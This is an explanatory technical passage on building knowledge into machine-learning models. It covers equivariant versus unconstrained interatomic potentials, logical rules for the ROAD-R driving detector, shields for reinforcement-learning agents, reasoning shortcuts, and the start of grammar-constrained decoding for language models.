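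$$\mathbf v_i = \sum_j w(r_{ij})\,\frac{\mathbf r_j - \mathbf r_i}{r_{ij}},$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours $j$, $r_{ij}$ is the distance to each, and $w$ is a small network. All the adjustable weights are inside $w$, which receives only distances, so turning the molecule turns the arrow by the same angle whatever the weights are. Suppose an atom has two neighbours at distance 1 and $w(1)=1$. If they sit on opposite sides, their contributions cancel, and if they sit at right angles, the arrow has length 1.41. The atom's distances to its neighbours are the same in both cases.

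A developer can instead use an ordinary network and train it on rotated copies of each structure, with the force labels rotated to match. This method, called data augmentation, requires no new DFT calculations. Finally, the developer can skip the rotated copies and hope that a large data set contains similar arrangements of atoms in enough different orientations for the network to learn the symmetry.

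*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies a network would need to learn each symmetry. The estimate assumes that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). An atom 4 Å from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere of area $4\pi \times 4^2 \approx 201$ Å$^2$. Dividing that area into patches of 0.1 by 0.1 Å gives about 20,000 orientations.

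| Symmetry | Transformed copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Translation within a repeating 10 Å box | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | $30! \approx 3 \times 10^{32}$ |

Almost every model therefore builds in symmetry under translation and reordering, but researchers disagree about whether to build in rotational symmetry too. They call a model "unconstrained" if it lacks built-in rotational symmetry, even though it usually has the other two.

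A network that has to learn a symmetry from data may predict poorly for orientations missing from that data. In *Certified World Models* (2026), networks were trained on a 50° wedge of a circle and tested on the whole circle. The equivariant network, which had the symmetry built in, had nearly the same error everywhere. A plain network made 88 times larger beat the equivariant one inside the wedge, but was still 10 to 155 times worse outside it. Training the plain network on rotated copies of the data closed the gap. Building in the symmetry gives the robustness that informed learning is meant to provide, but only against the shift that the symmetry describes.

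### How many samples an invariance is worth

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculate how many samples an invariance saves in kernel ridge regression, a method like the one Doumèche and colleagues used for noisy measurements. They assume that the inputs come from a smooth space of finite extent and that the true function is exactly invariant. If the symmetry consists of $|G|$ transformations, a model that uses it learns as much from $n$ samples as a model that doesn't use it learns from $|G|\,n$. For a function that stays the same under the 24 rotations of a cube, 1,000 samples with the symmetry are therefore as useful as 24,000 without it.

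Rotations through arbitrary angles form an infinite group, but the gain is not infinite. Instead, the problem loses dimensions. For a function with $s$ derivatives and $d$ input dimensions, the best error that anyone can guarantee normally falls like

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

With $s=d=1$, this is the $n^{-2/3}$ rate for learning a curve without an equation. The symmetry replaces $d$ with the number of dimensions left when all orientations of the same shape count as one point. There is also a constant factor that depends on the volume of the remaining space.

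Three atoms with a fixed centre of mass have six free coordinates. Rotational symmetry removes three, leaving three that describe the triangle's shape. With $s=6$, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Cutting the error to a ten-thousandth then takes 100,000 times as many samples instead of a million times as many.

The benefit shrinks for larger molecules. With 30 atoms, rotational symmetry reduces the number of dimensions only from 87 to 84, which barely changes the exponent. For finite groups, *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the saving approaches a factor of $|G|$, the size of the group, only as the number of samples grows. In that analysis, symmetry increases the effective size of a small data set by a smaller factor than that of a large one, contrary to the intuition that knowledge helps most when data are scarce.

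### NequIP and a thousandfold saving

The best-known claim that built-in symmetry reduces the need for training data comes from Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021), in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*. Their model, NequIP, passes numbers, vectors and more complicated geometric objects between neighbouring atoms. They report that it outperformed existing models with up to 1,000 times less training data, and that fewer than 1,000 reference calculations, sometimes only 100, were enough for an accurate potential.

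*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reproduces NequIP's learning curves for water, which plot force error against the number of training structures for four versions of the network. The first version passes only scalars. The second adds vectors, the third adds objects of rotation order 2, and the fourth adds objects of order 3. Higher orders can describe finer angular detail. The versions with directional features had lower errors, and their errors fell faster as data were added.

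All four versions, including the one that uses only plain numbers, predict energies that are exactly invariant to orientation. They differ in how much directional information they keep while respecting this symmetry, so the curves are evidence for a good way of building it in and don't measure the benefit of including it. The thousandfold saving comes from a comparison with other people's models, which differed in many respects. Creed and colleagues add that the gain in efficiency often disappears once the comparison allows for the extra parameters that equivariance brings.

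### AlphaFold 3 and other models without equivariance

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, gave each amino acid its own local coordinate frame. It compared points through these frames, so rotating the whole protein made no difference. AlphaFold 3 generates atom coordinates by diffusion, starting from random positions and removing noise step by step. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), its diffusion module uses neither rotational frames nor equivariant processing.

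*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaFold 3 as a case where an equivariant architecture offered no benefit and the developers used data augmentation instead. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are not a controlled comparison, because AlphaFold 3 also predicts complexes of proteins with other molecules. Augmentation still adds knowledge of the symmetry, but as a soft constraint through the training data instead of a restriction on the hypothesis set.

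Smaller experiments compare the same system with and without equivariance. *Predicting directional flexibility in proteins* (2026) describes a model that predicts how far each part of a protein moves and in which directions. Without equivariance, the error in the directional prediction rose from 0.88 to 1.05, while the correlation for the size of the movements hardly changed (0.89 and 0.88). Equivariance thus helped mainly with the output that rotates with the protein. In *Equivariant Efficient Joint Discrete and Continuous MeanFlow for Molecular Graph Generation* (2026), 93.0 per cent of the small molecules generated with an equivariant network were stable, compared with 88.1 per cent without one. The two networks also differed in type, so equivariance may not explain the whole gap.

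The strongest case against building in rotational symmetry comes from Bigi and colleagues' PET, a transformer that learns the symmetry from rotated copies of its training examples. On a benchmark for discovering stable materials, PET scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, a leading equivariant model, and 0.906 for a recent NequIP. It had the smallest errors of five models on a test based on crystal vibrations. On seven sets of molecules, it had lower energy errors than eSEN on all of them and lower force errors on five. In the molecular comparison, PET made up for the missing symmetry without extra labels by training for three times as many passes through the data as eSEN's developers had reported. Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computing was similar because each pass took less computing.

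PET's outputs follow the symmetry only approximately. Bigi and colleagues used it to relax 256,963 crystal structures to lower energies and checked whether each kept its initial symmetry. With a tolerance of 0.01 Å, 70 per cent did, and with a tolerance of 0.1 Å, 88 per cent did. Averaging predictions over many rotations reduces the problem. A little asymmetry can also be useful. One form of titanium is unstable but so symmetric that an equivariant model calculates zero force on every atom and leaves the structure unchanged, whereas PET relaxed it to a more stable one.

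Exact equivariance has drawbacks. Abbott and colleagues note that the number of operations in a standard equivariant layer grows with the sixth power of the highest rotation order, so doubling the order can multiply the work by 64. Developers therefore cap the order, usually at 4 or below. When an atom's surroundings have the symmetry of an octahedron, all directional features of orders 1 to 3 cancel out, and a network capped at 3 cannot recover the missing information. Abbott and colleagues tested this on gold crystals in which the atoms' surroundings were nearly octahedral. Equivariant models with too low a cap could not even fit some of the quantities in the training structure, so a truncated constraint can exclude correct answers as well as wrong ones.

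### What happens as models grow

If ordinary networks can learn rotational symmetry from enough examples, the advantage of building it in should shrink with scale. Researchers test this by fitting power laws, in which the error falls as $C^{-\gamma}$ as computing $C$ grows. A larger $\gamma$ means faster improvement.

Brehmer and colleagues simulated rigid objects that fall and collide, and trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one of similar design to predict the motion. Their fitted errors were

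$$\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}},$$

with the equivariant network second. The exponents are statistically compatible, and the equivariant network's error was about half as large at every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. With little data the gap was wider, but augmentation closed it when the plain network trained for thousands of passes. The amount of computing here is theoretical. Real training times for the same nominal budget differed by as much as a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant code made poorer use of the hardware.

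Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a stronger conclusion with real chemistry, using 34 million molecular structures and four networks. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the exponents they reported.

| Network | What it passes between atoms | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Data to halve the error | Compute to halve the error |
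|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | raw positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 0.142 | 9.4 times | 132 times |
| EGNN | numbers and arrows | 0.39 | 0.173 | 5.9 times | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.255 | 4 times | 15 times |
| eSEN | high-order geometric objects | 0.75 | 0.403 | 2.5 times | 6 times |

On these figures, the gap widens with scale. In a test with 1 per cent of the data and 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting but left the plain network's compute exponent at 0.14. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that removing three dimensions can hardly explain such large differences, since a molecule of $n$ atoms has about $3n$ dimensions. The theorem for kernel regression suggests the same for large molecules.

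Symmetry may not be the main cause of the differences in scaling. GemNet-OC passes only invariant quantities, yet it scaled better than EGNN, which passes vectors. The four networks also differ in many other ways, such as how many atoms they consider at once. The plain network may also be a weak baseline, a common fault in machine learning for fluid equations as well. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable on this task and used a basic message-passing network instead. PET also lacks built-in rotational symmetry, yet it matches or beats eSEN, the best scaler in the table. Much of the gap between the first and last rows probably comes from the plain network's design. The better evidence for symmetry is that eSEN scaled better when its maximum order rose from 2 to 4, although this again compares two equivariant networks.

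*Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, a newer study by Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), puts all such exponents in doubt. They trained an invariant model (M3GNet), an equivariant one (MACE) and PET on between 10,000 and 1.16 million crystal structures. For the same model, the exponent changed by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on how they chose the structures, which is comparable with many of the differences between networks in the table. PET performed best of the three. MACE normally beat M3GNet, but it did worse with 10,000 structures picked to cover many combinations of elements, one of the small-data settings where people most expect an equivariant model to have the advantage.

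Keane and colleagues also tested the models on a second collection with a different mix of chemistry. All three did worse when trained on a set that under-represented the elements in the test set than when trained on a random set of the same size. Building in the rule that energy is independent of orientation does not help with unfamiliar elements.

### Forces that create energy

The formula for the force at the start of this section also builds in conservation of energy. If every force is the slope of one energy function, moving an atom round a closed loop takes no net work, and an isolated molecule in a simulation keeps its total energy. Such forces are called conservative. Some recent models instead predict the forces directly, as a separate output. According to Bigi and colleagues, this makes them two to three times faster because they skip calculating the slope.

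A small error in a directly predicted force can add up. For example, an atom of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1 can circle at radius 1 with speed 1, so that its kinetic and potential energy are each one half. If the predicted force is correct except for an extra 1 per cent in the direction of motion, each turn raises the total energy by a fraction of about $0.01 \times 2\pi \approx 0.063$, and the energy doubles after about 11 turns. This faulty force turns with the atom and is therefore perfectly equivariant under rotation, which shows that rotational symmetry does not imply energy conservation.

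Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, found such problems in practice, including unstable molecular dynamics and structure searches that do not converge properly. At the strict tolerance in the crystal test with PET, direct forces reduced the share of structures that kept their symmetry from 70 to 16 per cent. Direct forces also gave noticeably different crystal vibrations, and Bigi and colleagues consider conservative forces safer for these. Models with direct forces often did worse in such applications even when their test errors were equal or lower.

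Energy conservation is also hard to learn from examples, because there is no known simple way to augment data with it, as there is with rotation. A force field is conservative if pushing atom A changes the force on atom B exactly as pushing B changes the force on A, in every direction. For 30 atoms, 4,005 pairs of numbers have to match, and checking them during training takes too much computation.

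Some researchers still favor predicting forces directly. *ADAPT* (2025) presents a model with separate networks for energy and force that beat a leading conservative model at relaxing structures. The common compromise is to train the model on direct forces first, which takes less computation, and then fine-tune it to compute forces as slopes of the energy. In simulations, a program can use the faster direct forces for most steps and regularly correct them with conservative ones.

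A model that conserves energy can still produce wrong simulations. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, construct a smooth, conservative potential that has tiny errors wherever there are training data but contains a false low-energy basin elsewhere. A simulation that starts in the basin stays trapped for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. They also prove, under further assumptions, that even symmetric models whose energy is a sum of local contributions can reach the wrong equilibrium. These are worst cases, and Ananth and Yue stress that they do not show that any existing model fails. One sufficient condition for an accurate equilibrium is that the predicted energy is never much lower than the true energy, even where there are no data.

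### The bitter lesson

Computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that use more computing eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. AlphaFold 3 and PET seem to be clear examples. Creed and colleagues also describe the reply that symmetries and conservation laws are truths about the world, not rules of thumb that a better method might improve on.

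A true rule may still not be worth building in, because a network may learn it easily and the layers that enforce it may be slow or restrictive. Developers' choices are consistent with Bigi and colleagues' count of transformed copies. Some large models no longer build in rotation, which a large training run can cover with copies, but they still build in reordering, which has too many copies to cover. Even PET's developers return to conservative forces for the final stage of training. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, recommend finding where a flexible model fails and adding only the knowledge needed there.

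The equivariant network's lead stayed roughly constant in Brehmer and colleagues' scaling experiments and grew in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's, so these studies do not show general methods steadily catching up. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites work in which augmentation was more accurate with little data but one form of built-in equivariance improved faster as data were added, which is the opposite of what Sutton's argument would suggest. Relative computing requirements may also shift again, since *E2Former-V2* (2026) reports a twentyfold speed-up for an equivariant model from code better suited to the hardware.

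Sutton's argument is about computing, but chemists are often short of labels. More labels are not always enough to make a better model. Creed and colleagues describe models that were trained on 400,000 carefully chosen structures and matched or beat models trained on a collection 250 times larger. Besides using equivariance, a laboratory that can run only a few hundred DFT calculations can start from a model that somebody else has trained on millions. When Bigi and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained PET on a smaller and more varied data set, it had half the error of a PET trained on the smaller set alone, and fine-tuning took less than a twentieth as many passes through the data.

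## Traffic rules that a road-scene detector must obey

Rules about everyday scenes are harder to get right than rotational symmetry, which is a fact of physics, because people have to write them. ROAD-R is a collection of driving videos with 243 such rules, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2023) used it to compare penalizing rule violations during training with correcting the detector's output.

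### Writing the rules

The videos come from ROAD, an older dataset of 22 videos filmed from a car in Oxford, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had drawn a box around each road user and traffic light and picked its labels from a list of 41: 10 agents (such as car or pedestrian), 19 actions (such as braking or crossing) and 12 locations. A detector has to find the boxes and, for each box, give every label a score between 0 and 1. It predicts the labels that score above a threshold, often 0.5.

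Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote a list of rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and then dropped any rule that even one annotated box broke. Of the 243 that remained, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together. Another 27 restrict who can do what. For instance, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Of the last two, one requires every box to have an agent, and the other requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Together the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels, or one in 440,000. Writing the rules took negligible effort compared with annotating the videos.

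None of these is a traffic law. The team left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so, and a detector has to report what they actually do.

### How often detectors broke them

The team trained six standard video detectors without the rules. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 per cent of their predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99 per cent did. Better accuracy did not mean fewer violations. All six detectors sometimes reported that a traffic light was both red and green.

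Most of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictory ones. A box with no label above the threshold breaks exactly two rules, the one that requires an agent and the one that requires a location. The typical prediction also broke about two rules, and the violation rate was highest at the highest threshold, where the fewest labels are kept. A missing label is still a fault, but the 90 per cent figure doesn't distinguish it from an impossible traffic light.

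### A penalty in training, a correction at the output

The penalty uses fuzzy logic to calculate $t(r)$, the degree to which a prediction satisfies rule $r$. Training then adds

$$\alpha \sum_{r} \big(1 - t(r)\big)$$

to the usual loss, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three versions of fuzzy logic. In the Łukasiewicz version, the penalty for reporting both red and green is the amount by which the two scores together exceed 1. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 therefore cost 0.4.

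The correction does not change the trained detector. A solver replaces each forbidden prediction with the permitted one that changes the fewest labels. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but with 41 labels the solver took at most about a thousandth of a second. In a second version, the penalty for changing a label is higher if the detector is usually accurate on that label and confident about it in this box.

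The next table averages the results over the six detectors. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision over all labels and frames. A detection counts if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Without the rules, the average score was 29.6.

| Method | Average change in accuracy | Range over the six detectors | Predictions that break a rule |
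|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz penalty | +0.69 | −0.32 to +1.38 | no significant reduction |
| Correction with fewest changes | −0.26 | −0.40 to −0.16 | none |
| Weighted correction | +0.07 | 0.00 to +0.18 | none |
| Penalty and weighted correction | +0.79 | −0.23 to +1.38 | none |

The penalty improved accuracy a little but didn't make the detectors compliant, while the correction made them compliant without improving accuracy. Giunchiglia and colleagues reported the best of three penalty weights and nine thresholds, so a difference of 0.07 may be luck. The other two versions of the penalty produced smaller gains (0.22 and 0.03). When a detection needed a closer overlap to count, the product version, which multiplies scores, did slightly better than the Łukasiewicz one.

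The penalty's failure to reduce violations is less surprising given that the Łukasiewicz version can be zero in training even when the detector predicts no agent. If all ten agents score 0.1, the scores add up to 1, and this version treats the rule "there is at least one agent" as fully satisfied. But no agent is above a threshold of 0.5, so the prediction breaks the rule.

The rules may explain why making the fewest changes can give a bad correction. The solver could make an empty box permitted by adding "car", but a car also needs a location and an action, which makes three changes. Adding "traffic light" takes only one, since a traffic light needs neither. The solver will therefore label every empty box as a traffic light.

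The penalty can also be applied to unlabelled videos, so the rules might reduce the need for labelled ones. Giunchiglia and colleagues did not test this and name it as an open question.

### Three hard output methods on one small rule set

Other methods build rules into the output in more sophisticated ways. To compare them, take three labels, "traffic light", "red" and "green", and three rules: anything red is a traffic light, anything green is a traffic light, and nothing is both red and green. Suppose a detector scores a box 0.4 for traffic light, 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels the box red and green but not a traffic light, which breaks all three rules.

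**Correcting the scores.** Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, raise the score of a general class to at least that of its subclasses. A rule that forbids two classes from occurring together needs an upper limit instead, and the result depends on which class is processed first. If red comes first, green can score at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The traffic light score then rises to 0.7, the larger of the two colours' scores, and the corrected prediction is a red traffic light. If green comes first, red can score at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the corrected prediction is a green traffic light.

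The layer needs a loss function designed for it. Suppose the box shows a green light, but the detector scores 0.3 for red and 0.1 for traffic light. The layer raises traffic light to 0.3 by copying the score for red. An ordinary loss would then reward a higher score for red, because that also raises the score for the correct label, traffic light. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that a subclass's score counts toward the general class only if the subclass is correct. Training then lowers the score for red and raises the score for traffic light.

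Their layer runs in time proportional to the number of rules. It handles only rules that require some label to be present, which excludes most of the rules in ROAD-R. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, extended the approach to all of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

**Conditioning the distribution.** This method treats the scores as independent probabilities, works out the probability of every combination, deletes the forbidden ones and rescales the rest:

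| Labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.237 |
| Traffic light | 0.048 | 0.158 |
| Traffic light, red | 0.112 | 0.368 |
| Traffic light, green | 0.072 | 0.237 |
| Four forbidden combinations | 0.696 | 0 |

The most probable permitted answer is again a red traffic light. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) compares conditioning during both training and use with conditioning during use alone. Conditioning during training requires the rescaled probabilities. Calculating them requires the total probability of all permitted combinations, which involves the same computationally demanding model counting as in the digit tasks. A detector in use needs only the most probable permitted combination in the table, and rescaling doesn't change which one that is. Finding it can also be hard, but is usually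 easier than counting.

Conditioning only at inference has a further advantage. Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that, if the true labels obey the rules, it never changes a prediction that was right on every label. Such a prediction was already the most probable of all combinations, so it is still the most probable of the permitted ones. The guarantee does not cover predictions that were only partly right, which matters because the ROAD-R score gives credit label by label.

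In tests on digits and two photo datasets with class hierarchies, both forms of conditioning beat a plain network and one trained with a semantic loss. The gains were smaller for larger networks but did not vanish. Conditioning during training mainly made the networks learn faster and added little by the end. Conditioning only at inference also makes it possible to change the rules later without retraining.

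**Semantic probabilistic layers.** Conditioning starts from independent scores, which cannot represent links between labels, as in the task with 0s and 1s. If a blurred figure is equally likely to be waiting on the pavement or walking in the road, independent scores also allow for someone waiting in the road, and conditioning removes that combination only if a rule forbids it. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, therefore replace the independent scores with a joint distribution $q$ that can represent such links:

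$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\; c(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\; c(x,y')} .$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is a combination of labels, and $c$ is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 otherwise. Both $q$ and $c$ are circuits of additions and multiplications with compatible structures, so a program can calculate the sum in time proportional to the product of their sizes, but the constraint circuit can be enormous. The layer replaces the network's last layer and works in both training and use.

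Ahmed and colleagues tested the new layer on finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 12-by-12 map from the game Warcraft II. The plain network gave a connected path on 57 per cent of maps and the best route on 55 per cent. Adding a semantic loss raised these figures to 61 and 59 per cent, and the new layer raised them to 100 and 78 per cent. However, the plain network classified 97.7 per cent of single squares correctly, against 96.3 per cent with the layer. When the layer misses the best route, it must still give a complete one, which may differ from the best route in many squares.

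### Larger rule sets and rules about numbers

These methods become slow as the rules multiply. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids much of the work by choosing the value of one output at a time. Before training, a program works out which early choices would leave a later output with no permitted value, and adds rules against them. In use, CASPER's layer goes through the outputs in a fixed order and takes the highest-scoring value still permitted for each. Where this overrides the network, the layer shifts the probabilities just enough to make the permitted value the most probable. Konathala and colleagues prove that the final answer obeys the rules for any input, any network and any order, as long as the rules do not contradict each other.

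The layer's output can depend on which label it starts with. In the traffic-light example, starting with red gives a red traffic light. If the layer starts with "traffic light", it rejects that label, which scored only 0.4, and the rules then exclude both colours. The resulting box has no labels, but it also satisfies the rules.

On 30-by-30 Warcraft maps, a plain network gave a valid path 6 per cent of the time and the lowest-weight path 5 per cent of the time. With CASPER, every path was valid and 12 per cent were the lowest-weight path. The other exact methods exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. The semantic probabilistic layer exceeded it even on the 12-by-12 maps that Ahmed and colleagues had completed, so the results evidently depend on how the rule is written and on the time limit.

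Konathala and colleagues also tested the layer separately in training and in use. On the smaller maps, 78.7 per cent of the paths were optimal with the layer in both, 78.3 per cent with it only in use, and 57.8 per cent with it only in training, compared with 59.7 per cent for the plain network. Nearly all of the benefit came from enforcing the rules at the output, whereas on ROAD-R the penalty in training had improved accuracy more. One likely reason is that a path with one missing square counts as a complete failure, so repairing it raises the score more than repairing one label out of 41.

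| Method | Changes training? | Changes use? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy penalty | yes | no | a penalty weight to tune, no guarantee |
| Corrected scores | yes, with the matching loss | yes | one pass through the rules |
| Conditioning in use | no | yes | a search for the best permitted answer |
| Conditioning throughout | yes | yes | model counting during training |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | yes | yes | circuits that can become very large |
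| CASPER | optional | yes | preparation that can grow exponentially when many outputs interact |

CASPER's proof covers choices between categories, not measured quantities. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that accepts both logical rules and linear inequalities. The user lists the rules in a text file, one per line. A rule might be "not red or not green" or, for a program that generates artificial patient records, "maximum haemoglobin minus minimum haemoglobin is at least 0". If that program outputs a maximum of 12 and a minimum of 13, a PiShield layer can repair the record by raising the maximum to 13. The repaired record is guaranteed to satisfy the inequality, but it may be unrealistic because it describes a patient whose haemoglobin never changes.

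The PiShield layer can be added to a finished model or used during training. Stoian and colleagues report that when it was used during training, accuracy on ROAD-R rose from 28.8 to 30.3, and a score for predicting gene functions rose from 0.225 to 0.241. For artificial tables constrained by up to 31 inequalities, a measure of how useful the data were for training other models rose from 0.430 to 0.458.

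### Shielding a learning agent

A self-driving car has to act as well as detect what is on the road. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions to take by trial and error, but some actions are too dangerous to try. A shield is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield can operate during training as well as afterwards, whereas an agent learns from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed.

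*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software library, TempestPy, that computes shields in advance. The developer supplies a safety requirement and a model of the environment, which lists the possible situations and the outcomes of each action. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the colour of other cars, which keeps the calculation manageable. To get a worst-case guarantee, the developer replaces chance events with an opponent that always picks the worst outcome.

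A small calculation shows what a shield does. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 22.5 metres here. The agent chooses an action once a second, and the shield permits an action only if the car will still be able to stop afterwards. With 40 metres to go:

| Action for the next second | Distance left afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Shield |
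|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate to 17 m/s | 24 m | 28.9 m | blocks |
| Hold 15 m/s | 25 m | 22.5 m | permits |
| Brake | 27.5 m | 10 m | permits |

If the agent maintains its speed, the shield will force it to brake a second later. The agent can therefore learn freely as long as it can still stop, and under these assumptions it never runs the light, even at the start of training.

On an icy road, where the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need 45 metres to stop. With 40 metres to go, it can no longer stop in time, even though the shield has permitted every action so far. The shield also has no effect if the camera misses the light. Marra and colleagues note that uncertainty may therefore require probabilistic guarantees, and that looking further ahead can require much more computation.

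### The car that takes pedestrians for red lights

All of these guarantees apply to the labels or states that a program receives, which may not match what is on the road. Marra and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network learns only from examples of when to stop, it can learn to report a red light whenever a pedestrian appears, because the car should stop in both cases. This is a reasoning shortcut, like the misread digits with correct sums.

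The trouble starts when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians:

| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle | What the emergency vehicle should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | drives on | drives on | drive on |
| Red light | red light | stops | drives on | drive on |
| Pedestrian | red light | stops | drives on | stop |

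The ordinary car makes the right decision in every row, so no amount of testing its decisions could have revealed the mistake. The emergency vehicle has correct rules and its program applies them correctly, but the vehicle still drives at the pedestrian. A checker that compares the decision with the reported labels finds nothing wrong.

ROAD-R's rules would not catch the error either. Under one rule, a pedestrian cannot signal red, but this network reports a red traffic light and no pedestrian, which the rules allow. However, ROAD-R's annotators labelled the agents directly, so a detector trained on those labels is less likely to confuse one agent with another.

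Output rules also apply only to boxes that the detector has found. If it overlooks a pedestrian completely, there is no box to correct.

### Wrong and missing rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues admit that their list is incomplete. Its rules cover one box at a time, so none covers the order in which a traffic light changes colour, although the team planned to add some that do. Other places would need other rules, such as rules about roads closed to large vehicles.

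Some of the rules are also wrong. The full list, which Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) printed with an earlier version of the paper, includes "A cyclist cannot brake". Another rule includes cyclists among the agents that can brake. The two rules don't contradict each other, but a detector that obeys both can never report a braking cyclist. The list also includes "A red traffic light cannot be amber". The videos come from a British city, and red and amber together is a standard British signal meaning "stop", according to The Highway Code's *Light signals controlling traffic*.

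Such rules survived because the team kept any rule that no annotated box broke, so a false rule stayed whenever the annotators had never used the two labels together. The procedure also removed true rules. The team dropped "An agent cannot move towards and away from the car at once" because some boxes carried both labels by mistake. Checking rules against data makes them fit the annotations, even where the annotations are wrong. The team recommends writing the rules before the annotation, which would have caught some of these labelling mistakes.

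No box in ROAD-R is labelled as a braking cyclist, so a detector cannot learn the combination from these videos. Under a soft constraint, the detector could still learn it later from videos with better labels, but a hard constraint would keep it from ever reporting a braking cyclist, however clear the picture. The accuracy score on ROAD-R would not show this problem, because the test labels never include a braking cyclist.

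### Auditing a partial guarantee

People usually defend such systems by saying that an explicit rule can at least be found and corrected. Anyone can read "A cyclist cannot brake" in the list and object to it. If a plain network had learned the same error from the videos, the error would be spread over millions of weights. With a method that acts only on the output, deleting one line fixes the rule, although a network trained without examples of braking cyclists may still not recognise one.

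An explicit rule layer also leaves a record, which a rule used only as a penalty in training does not. If the emergency vehicle fails to stop, an investigator can see that the program received "red light" and no pedestrian and applied the right rule, so the fault must be in the recognition. Marra and colleagues caution that such a record explains the logical steps faithfully but not how the network produced its labels.

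Where a full guarantee isn't achievable, they suggest certifying single components, giving bounds on probabilities, or limiting the guarantee to stated conditions. Suppose tests on dry roads in daylight show that a network fails to report at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and a proof shows that the car always brakes for a reported pedestrian. In those conditions, recognition errors then cause the car to miss braking for at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000. But the tests have to compare the network's labels with the actual pedestrians. Tests that only recorded whether the car stopped would have passed the network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights.

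## Language models held to a grammar

A road-scene detector chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a program can correct its answer afterwards. A language model writes text of any length, and programs usually make it follow a rule by intervening while it writes. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a program picks a token and adds it to the text.

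Another program often has to read a language model's output. It typically expects JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. A schema specifies which fields are required and what each may contain. One missing bracket can make the whole output unreadable. Constrained decoding prevents this by masking, at every step, all tokens that could not lead to a valid output.

### One output, token by token

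Before the model starts, a program compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with arrows that show what may come next. Brackets nested to any depth need a more powerful tool, a parser that tracks which brackets are still open. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), the parser takes the grammar and the unfinished text and returns the set of tokens allowed next.

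Suppose a company wants to know from a customer's email whether the customer has paid a bill. The schema has one field, "paid", which must be true or false. With invented probabilities, and ignoring spaces, the output might develop like this:

| Written so far | Model's favourite token | Allowed tokens | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `Sure` | `{` | `{` |
| `{` | `"paid"` | `"paid"` | `"paid"` |
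| `{"paid"` | `:` | `:` | `:` |
| `{"paid":` | `unknown` (60%) | `true` (30%), `false` (10%) | `true` |
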